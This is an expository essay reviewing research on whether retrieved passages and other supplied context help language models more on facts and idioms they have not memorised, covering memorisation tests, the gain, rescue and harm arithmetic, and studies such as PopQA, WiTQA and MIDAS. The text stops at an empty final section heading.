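# Does context help language models more when they lack the knowledge themselves?

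## Stored knowledge, supplied context, and how the benefit is measured

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time. Training on a very large collection of documents sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which piece comes next, and many facts from those documents can be recovered from the parameters alone. A user can also supply facts by adding text to the prompt. Whether this text helps most when the parameters hold nothing relevant, as seems natural to expect, depends a good deal on how "helps" and "hold" are defined.

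*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes an example question about which well-known band gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. The correct answer is Oasis. A model given only the question has to rely on *parametric knowledge*, the information it can produce from its trained parameters with nothing relevant in the prompt. Its *closed-book accuracy* is the share of questions it gets right in that condition. A paragraph about the club pasted above the question would be *supplied context*, text added to the prompt to help with an item. A dictionary definition of an unfamiliar word or a sentence showing how people use it would also count. In *retrieval*, often called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, a program searches a text collection and places the results in the prompt.

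The paragraph's effect depends on its content. If it includes the sentence "Oasis first performed at the Boardwalk", it is *answer-bearing*. If it only describes the Boardwalk as a Manchester club where guitar bands started out in the early 1990s, it is a *cue*, which makes the answer easier to infer or recall without stating it. A careless search for "boardwalk" might also return an irrelevant page about seaside promenades.

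Researchers make these distinctions differently. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, gave a model questions about web pages that an automated agent had visited earlier, with and without the record of one visit in the prompt. They called a record answer-bearing if the benchmark's scorer would accept its text as containing the correct answer and few other records passed the same check. The same records raised accuracy by 33 percentage points more on questions for which they passed this check than on similar questions for which they did not (95% interval 21 to 46).

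*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead counts context as sufficient if a reader could work out a plausible answer from it, whether or not that answer is correct. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, even though the word "France" never appears. Simply searching the text for the correct answer matched the human label in 81% of 115 hand-labelled cases, so it is a usable shortcut but makes errors.

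Joren and colleagues also give a good example of a cue. One question is which role the actress who starred in *Claudine's Return* played on *Married... with Children*. The context lists actresses but not their roles, so a model can answer only by combining the context with knowledge it already stores.

Irrelevant text can change a model's answers. When Yang and colleagues paired records with questions at random, adding the record turned 11.8% of wrong answers right and 14.5% of right answers wrong. These figures are upper bounds on the effect of irrelevant text, because the records were real pages from the same domain as the questions, and those that happened to contain the answer helped more often than the rest (15.5% against 10.1%). Still, a small effect of "context" may reflect only a changed prompt. Comparing against a question with no added text mixes the effect of the information with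 the effect of a longer prompt. Yang and colleagues partly guard against this by putting the same four unrelated records in the prompt in both conditions.

### Gain, rescue and harm

Write A0 for closed-book accuracy and A1 for accuracy on the same items with supplied context. The *context gain* is

G = A1 − A0.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, define the same quantity under the name "context gap". To ask whether context helps more where knowledge is missing, one computes G separately for unmemorised and memorised items and subtracts:

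gain difference = G(unmemorised) − G(memorised).

A positive value means that context helped more on the unmemorised items.

G is a net figure, and it hides two opposite movements. Let the *rescue rate* r be the share of closed-book failures that context corrects, and the *harm rate* h the share of closed-book successes that it spoils. Failures make up 1 − A0 of the items, and context adds r(1 − A0) to the total of correct answers. Successes make up A0, and context removes hA0. So

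G = r(1 − A0) − hA0.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly closed-book. With a passage in the prompt, it corrects 20 of its 40 wrong answers but gets 6 of the 60 it had right wrong. The share of wrong answers corrected, r, is then 0.5, and the share of right answers lost, h, is 0.1. The gain is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.14, so accuracy rises 14 points, from 60% to 74%. If the model had corrected 6 answers and lost 6, the gain would be zero even though 12 answers had changed. A zero gain can also mean that no answers changed. Zhang and colleagues point out that when closed-book performance is poor, this may be because the model lacks the capability to use the text it is given.

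Real numbers of this kind appear in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), an early large study of retrieval. It used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works of widely varying fame. OpenAI's GPT-3 (version davinci-003) answered them closed-book and again with the single best paragraph that a search program, Contriever, found in Wikipedia. Per 100 questions:

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
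|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 24 (83% of paragraphs contained the answer) | 10 (14% did) |
| Wrong closed-book | 17 (88% did) | 49 (11% did) |

Accuracy is 34% closed-book and 41% with retrieval, a gain of 7 points. Retrieval corrects 17 of the 66 answers that were wrong closed-book, a rescue rate of 26%, and spoils 10 of the 34 that were right, a harm rate of 29%. At first sight, retrieval looks about as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one.

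However, multiplying through by the percentages in brackets gives approximate rates for each kind of paragraph. Paragraphs that contained the answer rescued about 74% of failures and harmed about 7% of successes. Paragraphs that didn't contain it rescued under 5% of failures and harmed about two thirds of successes. So most of the harm came from failed searches, and very little from text that contained the answer. The model dates from 2022, so these exact rates may not hold for current models. But for any model, we can't learn much about how stored knowledge and good context interact from an average over context of unknown quality.

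If two groups have the same r and h, the one with lower closed-book accuracy shows the larger gain by arithmetic alone.

### Tests of memorisation

To measure the gain difference, researchers must sort items into memorised and unmemorised. For most models, only the developer can inspect the training data, so researchers use behavioural tests or proxies instead. A *memorised item* is one that passes such a test. Because the tests disagree, the label is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

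In the simplest test, the model completes a fixed phrase. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, gave models idioms without their last word, such as "every cloud has a silver", and counted an idiom as memorised if the model supplied the missing word, in this case "lining". The pass mark was generous and varied by model. For models with open weights, the first token of the missing word had to be among the five most likely continuations; for closed models, one success in five runs was enough. The test also doesn't fully measure what researchers usually want to know, because a model could complete an idiom without storing anything about its meaning.

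Completion can also succeed on text that was never in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the models could reproduce from the first (a token is a word or part of one). They then deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences word for word. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments had survived the deletion, and some sequences followed a pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. That drop suggests that most of the surviving completions relied on stored text that was similar to the deleted sequences but not identical.

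A second approach treats a correct closed-book answer as proof of storage, which is convenient but errs in both directions. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the fact, or it may have guessed from the Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. They re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier work had treated as stored in GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. They judged that 510 probably rested on such shortcuts and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. A model can also store a fact and still answer the question incorrectly. If a study uses the same closed-book answers both to sort the items and to calculate A0, the unmemorised group starts at 0% and the memorised group at 100%, so the gain difference cannot be negative.

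Using popularity as the measure avoids that circularity. *When Not to Trust Language Models* used monthly Wikipedia page views of a question's subject as a proxy for how often the subject appears on the web, and so in training data. Page views correlated only loosely with accuracy, at roughly 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for a small one. For some kinds of question, popularity did not predict accuracy. Models often named the right country for obscure places, apparently by guessing from the place's name, and for questions about colour they often gave the most common answer, such as red. Popularity also changes over time, so this year's page views may not reflect how often a subject appeared in a model's training data.

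Dates seem to offer a cleaner way to separate what a model has stored from what it has not. A model cannot have stored a word that nobody used until after its *training cutoff*, the date after which no text entered its training data. *KoAGE* (2026) uses this to split 4,271 dated Korean coinages into those from before and after each model's cutoff. However, stated cutoffs can be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can run a few months past the stated date. It recommends the release date as a strict upper limit, except where a developer later updates the standing instructions that accompany each prompt. Reliable knowledge also often ends before the stated cutoff. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, *LLMLagBench* (2025) places that end in September 2023, nearly a year before the declared cutoff, while the model's own answer when asked is September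 2021. *Dated Data* (2024) traces such mismatches partly to old text in newer web crawls and partly to imperfect removal of duplicates, and finds that the effective cutoff differs between sources of text within a single model. The date test is therefore fairly safe for words coined well after a model's release, but much less informative for earlier ones, since a model may never have learned a word that was in circulation before its cutoff.

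Finally, a test can reproduce the conditions of training. Calderon and colleagues cut a Wikipedia passage off just before the answer and have the model continue it, or answer a question placed at the end. A fact is *encoded* if the model can reproduce it in a setting like its training text, and *recalled* if the model can also give it in answer to a plain question. The test finds stored facts that plain questions miss. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, which weakens the case for using popularity to measure storage. A correct continuation can also come from inference or an educated guess, so the researchers turn off step-by-step reasoning and exclude guessable answers to limit this. They accept that the test may still overlook some encoded facts. The hundred or so words before the gap are also a rich cue, so I think testing for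 storage this way is hard to distinguish from supplying context.

### Predictable text and contextual memorization

One weakness of several of these tests is that they count success as storage even when the text was easy to predict. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition of memorization to address this in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. For example, most models can count from 1 to 1,000 even if they have never seen that exact string. Similarly, if an English speaker and a German speaker both learn a German paragraph by heart, the German speaker's recital depends less on rote memory because they could have guessed many of the words from grammar and meaning.

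Their measure, *contextual memorization*, puts a number on the difference. ("Context" here means general patterns of the language, not text in a prompt.) Train one model on the full data and another on the same data without the string in question. Follow the second model's loss on that string through training, where loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and take the lowest value it reaches. That value shows how well a model can do on the string by learning from everything else. The string counts as memorised only once the first model's loss drops below it, and the score is the size of the drop as a fraction:

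score = (lowest loss without the string − loss with it) / lowest loss without the string.

If the lowest loss without the string is 0.8 and the loss with it is 0.6, the score is 0.25. This test probably would not flag a phrase like "Good morning" as memorised, but a test with one fixed threshold for all strings would.

The measure needs the training data and, in its exact form, a new training run for every string. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tried a less demanding check on 10,000 strings that earlier work had listed as memorised by Pythia-1B, a small open model. OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different collection, reproduced 52% of them with at least 90% accuracy, and on 39% it matched or beat Pythia. They conclude that such strings are predictable rather than memorised. This is convincing for runs of numbered variables, but their examples also include a Mozilla licence notice and verses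 from the Book of Acts, which appear all over the web, so both models may well have stored them. The 39% is better read as an upper limit on how much was merely predictable.

Predictable items can distort the gain difference if they are counted as memorised. A model can answer them correctly closed-book without having stored the specific facts. Context can then add little, and the small gain looks like an effect of stored knowledge.

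### Three views

One view is that context fills gaps in a model's stored knowledge. A passage can add the most when the model lacks the fact, so the gain difference should be positive, especially when the passage contains the answer.

Another possibility is that context mostly helps a model use what it already stores. If so, a cue should help most with facts that the model encodes but fails to recall, and little with facts that it never encoded.

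Stored knowledge may also compete with the context. A model that strongly favors one answer from its parameters may keep giving that answer regardless of what the prompt contains. This should be clearest in a *knowledge conflict*, where the supplied text contradicts that answer.

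## The view that context makes up for missing knowledge

The most direct way to test this view is to sort items by whether a model has memorised them, add context to all of them and compare the gains in the two groups. Kim and colleagues did this with idioms, in the study whose completion test appeared in the previous section. Idioms suit this test because convention largely determines their meaning. Someone who has never met "kick the bucket" can't work out from the words that it means to die, but could guess it from a sentence about an unclaimed inheritance.

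### Idioms with and without a sentence

Their dataset, MIDAS, pairs 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish with their figurative meanings. Most come from dictionaries. The researchers had a language model remove etymologies and other asides from the definitions without showing it the idioms, so that it could not add its own interpretations of them. Human annotators then checked the results.

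Each test question asks what an idiom means and offers five options. Two of the four wrong options resemble the idiom's wording, which should mislead a model that reads it literally, and two resemble its true meaning. The selection program skips the closest 1% of candidates to avoid questions with two defensible answers. With roughly 10,000 idioms per language, that excludes about a hundred near-synonyms, so the wrong options are related to the right one but probably not very hard to tell apart from it.

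The model answers every question three times, with the right option in a new position each time, and scores only if it picks that option in all three trials. A model that always chooses the first option scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores under 1%. The rule also magnifies changes in accuracy. If the three answers were independent, raising single-trial accuracy from 81% to 94% would raise the score from 53% to 83%. The answers are surely not independent, but a 30-point jump in the score can still come from a smaller change in single-trial accuracy.

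Kim and colleagues sorted the idioms by asking each model for the missing last word. Some last words are easy to guess without remembering the idiom, so they first removed short idioms (under four words in English, German and Chinese, under three in the other languages) and idioms whose last word is close in meaning to an earlier one. They also removed idioms whose ending the model could predict from only the few words before it, and idioms that share an opening, such as "back in the day" and "back in the game". These filters removed about three quarters of the English idioms and 40% of the Korean ones.

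The study covered four models from 2024: Aya-Expanse-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Without a sentence for context, every model did better on memorised idioms than on unmemorised ones in every language, by between 4 and 16 percentage points. Aya scored 86.9% on memorised English idioms and 73.6% on unmemorised ones. It scored 60.1% and 46.6% in Korean, and 60.6% and 51.2% in Turkish. GPT-4o scored higher throughout, including 96.4% and 90.4% in English.

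These figures also show that whether a model can complete an idiom is only a rough guide to whether it knows the meaning. GPT-4o knows the meaning of nine in ten English idioms that it failed to complete, and Aya gets the meaning wrong for four in ten Korean idioms that it can complete. If context helps because knowledge is missing, sorting idioms this way will make the effect look smaller than it is.

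For the context condition, the researchers added one line to the prompt: a dictionary's example sentence containing the idiom. The sentence for "every dog has its day" ends "and I have had mine", which is only a cue. They used about 3,700 idioms per language and left out Arabic, for which they had no sentences. The results for Aya-Expanse-32B, in order of how many idioms it had memorised, were:

| Language | Idioms memorised | Accuracy without sentence | Accuracy with sentence | Gain (points) |
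|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.0% | 74.8% | 82.6% | 7.8 |
| English | 80.4% | 82.4% | 92.8% | 10.3 |
| German | 56.4% | 72.5% | 87.2% | 14.7 |
| Korean | 36.6% | 52.8% | 82.8% | 30.0 |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 48.0% | 75.2% | 27.2 |

The gain is larger in languages where the model has memorised a smaller share of the idioms, with only Korean and Turkish out of order. The other models show a similar contrast. GPT-4o gained 3.7 points in English and 19.5 in Turkish, and Qwen went from 37.3% to 69.2% in Turkish. No model lost accuracy in any language, although DeepSeek-V3 gained only 0.4 points in Chinese, where it already scored 95.4%.

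The gap-filling view predicts this, but a comparison between languages is weak evidence for it. The example sentences come from different dictionaries, and a sentence written by a Korean lexicographer may reveal more of an idiom's meaning than a quotation in the English Wiktionary. The models are also better at reading some languages than others. A fairer test would use a single language and measure whether the sentence helped more on the idioms the models had not memorised.

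Kim and colleagues also made that comparison and report that context helps Qwen2.5-32B more on idioms it has not memorised. They interpret this as context compensating for gaps in parametric knowledge. Across idioms, they correlated whether the model had memorised the idiom with how much the sentence improved its answer. A negative correlation means that unmemorised idioms gained more. The correlations were −0.071 in English, −0.061 in German and −0.074 in Chinese, all statistically significant. In Korean (−0.003) and Turkish (−0.020), they were indistinguishable from zero.

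Across all four models and five languages, 12 of the 20 correlations were significant, and all 12 were negative. The other eight were close to zero, four of them slightly positive. The direction is fairly consistent, but the effect is small. For a rough conversion into accuracy points, suppose an idiom counts as +1 if the usage sentence corrected the answer, −1 if it spoiled the answer and 0 otherwise, and suppose that few answers were spoiled. Qwen had memorised 74% of the English idioms, and the sentence raised its English accuracy by 9 points. A correlation of −0.071 then means that accuracy rose about five points more on unmemorised idioms than on memorised ones. Without the sentence, Qwen's accuracy was nearly 16 points lower on unmemorised English idioms than on memorised ones. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that a usage sentence narrows the gap and leaves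 most of it in place.

The Korean results do not fit this view well. Context sentences helped every model far more in Korean than in English, German or Chinese, yet in none of the four models did memorisation predict which Korean idioms would benefit. One possible explanation is that models can often complete a Korean idiom without knowing its meaning. Qwen chose the right meaning for only 62% of the Korean idioms it could complete, so it had plenty of room to improve on both memorised and unmemorised idioms. In English, it already scored 93% on the memorised idioms, which left little room for improvement. A later section discusses how much of the difference in gains comes from that alone.

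Kim and colleagues' data do help with another possible confounder, the transparency of the idioms. "Every cloud has a silver lining", for example, is easier to work out than "kick the bucket". Models tended to have memorised the idioms they rated as more transparent. If sentences were especially useful for opaque idioms, models could gain more from context on idioms they had not memorised, even if memory itself made no difference. However, the researchers found no clear relationship between transparency and the gain from context.

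A definition supplies missing knowledge more directly than a usage sentence does. In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues selected Korean and Turkish idioms that Aya or Qwen had got wrong in all three trials. They then asked that model to write a sentence using each idiom, with or without its meaning in the prompt. One Korean idiom, *georeumbal tada*, literally "to ride the walking foot", describes a small child learning to walk. Without the meaning, Aya wrote about a woman stepping carefully around snow on the floor. With it, Aya wrote that the family's youngest had started learning to walk and that the whole house was laughing. GPT-4o, which graded the sentences, gave higher scores when the prompt included the meaning.

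Definitions also improved the grading. On these sentences, GPT-4o's scores barely correlated with human scores when the prompt gave only the idiom (a rank correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement). When the prompt also gave the meaning, the correlation rose to 0.74. For translations, it rose from 0.40 to 0.62. These are large effects from context that contains the answer. But the writing experiment used only idioms that the model had failed on, so it can't show whether definitions help less with familiar ones.

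### Picking the option that fits

A model could answer many of the multiple-choice questions in MIDAS correctly without connecting the meaning to the idiom. If the idiom in Aya's sentence about the youngest child were replaced with a blank, a reader who knows no Korean could still choose "learns to walk" from the five possible meanings, because it is the only one likely to fit. The study has no condition with the idiom blanked out, so its results don't show how often models could get the answer this way.

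There is also some reason to doubt that models make good use of the context in such sentences. *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) tested whether models can use the surrounding sentence to tell if an expression is literal or figurative. In earlier tests of this kind, grammar often revealed the answer. "He kicked the tin bucket angrily" has to be literal, because the added word breaks up the idiom. Mi and colleagues kept the expression identical in both uses, so that only the rest of the sentence showed which was meant. "Against the grain", for example, is literal in advice about sanding wood but figurative in a sentence about someone reluctantly giving in out of duty.

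Their dataset, DICE, has 402 expressions and 2,066 sentences, half of them literal. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, and annotators trained in linguistics kept only those that could not be read figuratively. The figurative sentences came from existing collections. The researchers asked 13 models to label each sentence. In the strictest scoring, a model gets credit for an expression only if it correctly labels every sentence containing that expression.

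The best model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, labelled 88% of sentences correctly but got only 60% of expressions entirely right. The figures for GPT-4o were 84% and 49%. Mi and colleagues conclude that models do not use context effectively, based on drops like these and on how much the scores varied with the wording of the prompt.

The drop is weaker evidence than it looks. DICE has about five sentences per expression. If a model's errors were scattered at random, 88% accuracy on sentences would leave roughly 53% of expressions free of errors, which is below the 60% that Llama 3.1 achieved. The strict score therefore mostly reflects the sentence error rate. However, the sentence scores may overstate the models' ability. The figurative sentences average 28 words and the literal ones 15, and GPT-4 wrote only the literal ones, so models could tell them apart by length and style.

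The errors of weaker models are more informative. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters labelled every figurative sentence correctly for 93% of expressions, but every literal sentence correctly for only 25%. It seems to have recognised the idiom and labelled it figurative regardless of context. Llama 3.1 405B scored 79% and 80% on the same measures, so it shows no such bias. In DICE, then, a model often fails because its stored knowledge of the idiom overrides the context, which suggests competition between the two more than a general inability to read. In the MIDAS questions, by contrast, the sentence has to supply a meaning that the model may not have stored.

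The best reply to the objection is that context can fill a gap by helping a model pick the meaning that fits. People learn most of their vocabulary this way. If a model doesn't know an idiom and the rest of the sentence leads it to the right meaning, context has made up for the missing knowledge, whether or not the model would recognise the idiom later. The objection also doesn't explain away the difference in gains. A model that relied entirely on fit would reach about the same accuracy on memorised and unmemorised idioms, and it would gain more on the unmemorised ones because its accuracy on them starts lower.

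The objection does limit how far the size of the gains carries over to ordinary use, where the model isn't given five options to choose from. The writing experiment had no options, but it gave the model the idiom's meaning. Neither experiment tests whether a model can read an unfamiliar idiom in a sentence and explain it in its own words.

### How often a fact appears in training text

The gap-filling view grew out of work in 2022 on factual questions, not idioms. That work found that models answer questions about rare facts badly and that retrieval helps most on those questions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) show the link to missing knowledge most clearly in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, because they counted how often each fact occurred in the models' training text.

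They ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of training text to identify the people, places and things that each document mentions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This is a crude measure, since a document can name both without saying that Dante was born there. In a hand check of 300 such documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting both names still predicted accuracy much better than counting one, and among questions whose two names rarely appeared together, the count for either name alone no longer predicted it.

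The main result was that accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents in the training data. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of general-knowledge questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. The GPT-Neo models showed the same trend.

Questions about obscure things don't seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply where there had been many documents but hardly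 changed where there had been few, because the original model had mostly got those questions wrong anyway. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain some of the fall, but it is hard to see how shorter training alone would produce that pattern.

Models lack many rare facts because they saw them too seldom, and context makes up for this. When Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models a 300-word passage containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply. With three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search, the models were more accurate than without context at every level of frequency. In both cases, accuracy improved most on rare questions.

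In the same experiment, models given the right passage did better on rare questions than on common ones, as did people. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that questions about obscure subjects tend to ask for simple facts and that the Wikipedia articles about them are shorter, so the answer is easier to find. If so, rare questions have a higher rescue rate, in the terms of the previous section, because the reading is easier, and they would gain more from a passage even if memory played no part. The difference in gain between rare and common questions therefore mixes the effect of missing knowledge with that of easier reading, and these results do not separate the two.

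Kandpal and colleagues had an original and a retrained model that differed mainly in whether they had seen certain facts, but they don't report testing both with the missing passages. That test would have compared the same questions with and without stored knowledge, so neither question difficulty nor article length could have explained the result.

### Retrieval on rare and popular questions

*When Not to Trust Language Models* reached similar conclusions using page views and the PopQA questions from the previous section. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, GPT-3 (davinci-003) answered 19% correctly without help, compared with about a third over the whole set. A much smaller GPT-Neo model, with 2.7 billion parameters, did better than GPT-3 on the same 4,000 questions when it was given a retrieved paragraph.

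For popular subjects, GPT-3 answered as well or better without a retrieved paragraph. The search program Contriever, which matches passages by learned similarity, gave better results overall than BM25, which matches words. BM25 did better for the most obscure subjects, because unusual names are easy to find by their spelling.

Page views describe the subject of a question, not the fact it asks for. Wikipedia has a lot of text about George H. W. Bush, for example, but only a little of it concerns where he studied. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) built a dataset around this distinction called WiTQA, with 14,837 questions on 32 kinds of relation, such as a person's birthplace or a film's director. For each question, they counted how often the introductions of Wikipedia articles mention the subject, and how often those introductions mention the subject together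 with that kind of fact. Closed-book accuracy rose steadily with both counts but not with page views, which suggests the counts are a better guide to what a model has stored.

WiTQA also supplies a passage that supports the answer to each question, so Maekawa and colleagues could compare passages found by a search program with passages known to support the answer. They tested ten models, from Flan-T5-small (60 million parameters) to the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

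Retrieval corrected GPT-3.5's answer in one of their examples and made it wrong in another. Asked where the novelist Ellen Litman was educated, the model answered Stanford, then changed its answer to the University of Pittsburgh when given a short biography. Asked where Bush was educated, it correctly answered Yale. The search program then found a passage about his presidential library, which is on the Texas A&M campus, and the model changed its answer to Texas A&M.

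The averages match these examples. GPT-3.5's closed-book accuracy was high for facts that Wikipedia mentions often and fell steeply for those with fewer than about ten mentions. Retrieved passages made this drop much smaller for rare facts but lowered accuracy on common ones. Small and medium-sized models gained up to 49 points overall from retrieval, while the GPT models gained little and sometimes lost accuracy.

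The harm went away when the models received the supporting passage instead of a retrieved one. Every model improved overall, and GPT-3.5 improved on popular questions as well as rare ones. So the losses on popular questions came from searches that returned the wrong text, which agrees with the PopQA figures in the previous section. When a passage lacked the answer, the GPT models often replied that the context did not provide the information. These replies were counted as errors and made up part of the loss. The prompt told the models to answer "given a context and a question", so they may have been following the instruction. Maekawa and colleagues note that they tuned their prompts very little.

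Flan-T5-small reached 78% with the supporting passages, which is notable support for the claim that context can stand in for stored knowledge, since a model of that size stores very little. The score somewhat overstates the benefit of context, because nearly all the questions entered the dataset only after GPT-3.5 had answered them correctly from their passages, which favours passages that are easy to use. Context can supply missing facts, but the model must still be able to understand the passage. One passage described Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Mary White and the mother of Charles Wesley. Asked for Charles Wesley's mother, the model answered Mary White. Maekawa and colleagues found that small models often choose a name that appears near the question's words in the passage.

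Retrieval is also least reliable in one of the cases where it might be most useful. Maekawa and colleagues split the questions into four groups, according to whether the subject was common or rare and whether the particular fact was. When both were common, the GPT models answered over 80% correctly without retrieval. When both were rare, even GPT-4 did poorly, and the search programs did better. Searching was hardest for rare facts about common subjects, where fewer than 60% of the retrieved passages contained the answer, because the one useful passage was among many others about the same subject.

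For retrieval in practice, these results support the gap-filling view more firmly than the idiom correlations do. They are less clear about the role of memory. In both datasets, the search succeeds at different rates for rare and popular questions, so the gain reflects the search as well as the model. Using the supporting passages removes that problem. WiTQA also reduces the difference in difficulty that affected Kandpal and colleagues' comparison, because it uses the same kinds of relation across levels of frequency. However, a model that already answers most popular questions has little to gain from a perfect passage, so a larger gain on rare questions is almost inevitable when the supporting passages are used.

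### What larger and later models changed

In PopQA, nearly all the improvement from larger models was on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Kandpal and colleagues did find steady improvement on rare questions as the BLOOM models grew, but it was so slow that, by their estimate, a BLOOM model would need between a quadrillion and a quintillion parameters to match people or a strong specialised system. They thought collecting more text was no more promising, because the same facts tended to be common or rare in all five collections they examined, even though the collections were assembled separately.

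Larger models needed help less often. Maekawa and colleagues tested a simple rule that used retrieval only for questions below certain frequencies, and tuned it for each model. With the best settings, the rule used retrieval for 43% of questions with Llama-2-70B and 28% with GPT-4. This suggests that larger models still had gaps in their knowledge in 2023, but that the gaps were in rarer facts.

Later work gives good reason to distrust the estimate of a quintillion parameters. The estimate extends a line fitted to one family of models from 2022, which was trained on far less text than its successors. Gemini-3-Pro encoded nearly all the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, even those from little-visited pages, and no known model has close to even a quadrillion parameters.

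Researchers still treat rare facts as a problem for language models. *RPDR* (2026), which proposes a way to train better search programs for questions about rare facts, says that models tend to confuse these facts with more popular ones. But its claim that models fail to memorise rare facts relies on Kandpal and colleagues' results, which come from models that are now four years old.

The experiments of 2022 to 2024 still show that good passages correct wrong answers, and correct more of them where closed-book accuracy is low. But it is now less safe to infer that a model lacks a fact because the fact is rare. In 2022, a wrong answer about an obscure novelist usually meant that the model had never learned the fact. If a model stores most facts of this kind, the same wrong answer may mean that it failed to recall one, and a passage that corrects the answer may help in some way other than supplying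 missing knowledge.

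## The view that context works by helping a model use what it stores

A passage can correct a wrong answer without supplying the missing fact. Someone who can't say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may remember when told that the band came from Manchester and included two brothers. The hint leaves out the name, so it helps only a person who has already heard of Oasis.

On this view, context often helps a language model recall facts it already stores. A wrong closed-book answer doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, because it may store the fact but fail to produce it, and a cue can make such a fact recallable. So if researchers label items "unmemorised" because the model got them wrong closed-book, some of the gain they then see from context comes from better access to stored knowledge rather than from new information.

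A passage that states the answer should raise accuracy whether context fills gaps in a model's knowledge or helps the model use what it stores, so such passages can't distinguish the two views. Cues are a better test because, on the second view, they should help mainly with facts the model stores.

### Facts that models encode but do not recall

Calderon and colleagues provide the main evidence for the first step. They tested 13 models, from Gemma3-1B to GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact comes with ten questions. Two are the encoding tests, four are plain questions with no passage, and four are multiple-choice versions of the plain questions.

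One source text describes the Scottish band Love and Money. It names three founders who came from the group Friends Again and stops at "along with bassist". A model that continues with "Bobby Paterson" has reproduced the fact. Two of the plain questions ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article's and the other in everyday wording. The other two are reverse questions, which name Paterson and ask for the band.

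The models answered every question eight times and passed it if more than half of the gradable answers were right. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of the two encoding tasks. It knows the fact only if it passes all four plain questions. Calderon and colleagues asked the plain questions with and without *thinking*, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. This gives five profiles, and a model's facts divide among them as follows:

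| Model | Encoded, known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known | Not encoded, not known | Not encoded, known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma3-27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemma3-1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |

The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts despite encoding them, and with thinking that share fell to 11–12%. Larger Gemma models encoded far more facts than smaller ones but also had more encoded facts that they could not recall.

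Gemini-3-Pro encoded 93% of the facts that it did not know without thinking, compared with 63% for Gemma3-27B and 14% for Gemma3-1B. A closed-book failure is therefore reasonable evidence that a fact is "unmemorised" in a very small model but poor evidence in a frontier model, at least for facts like these.

However, the gap between encoding and recall is wider because the standard for encoding is lower. A fact counts as encoded with one success out of two, but as known only with four out of four, including two questions that run in the opposite direction from the source text. On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded, leaving 17% unrecalled, about half the share under the full definition.

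In the strongest models, popularity affects recall much more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro's encoding rate differed by only 5 points between the two groups. Among the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, a difference of 21 points. In small models such as Gemma3-4B, the encoding gap is much larger.

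Reverse questions show a similar gap between what models store and what they can produce. When the models had to produce the answer, nearly all did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, recalled 74% in reverse. When the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in one. The models may have done better with options partly because they could eliminate wrong ones. For example, the options for the Love and Money question include Friends Again, which the question rules out.

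### Doubts about the encoding test

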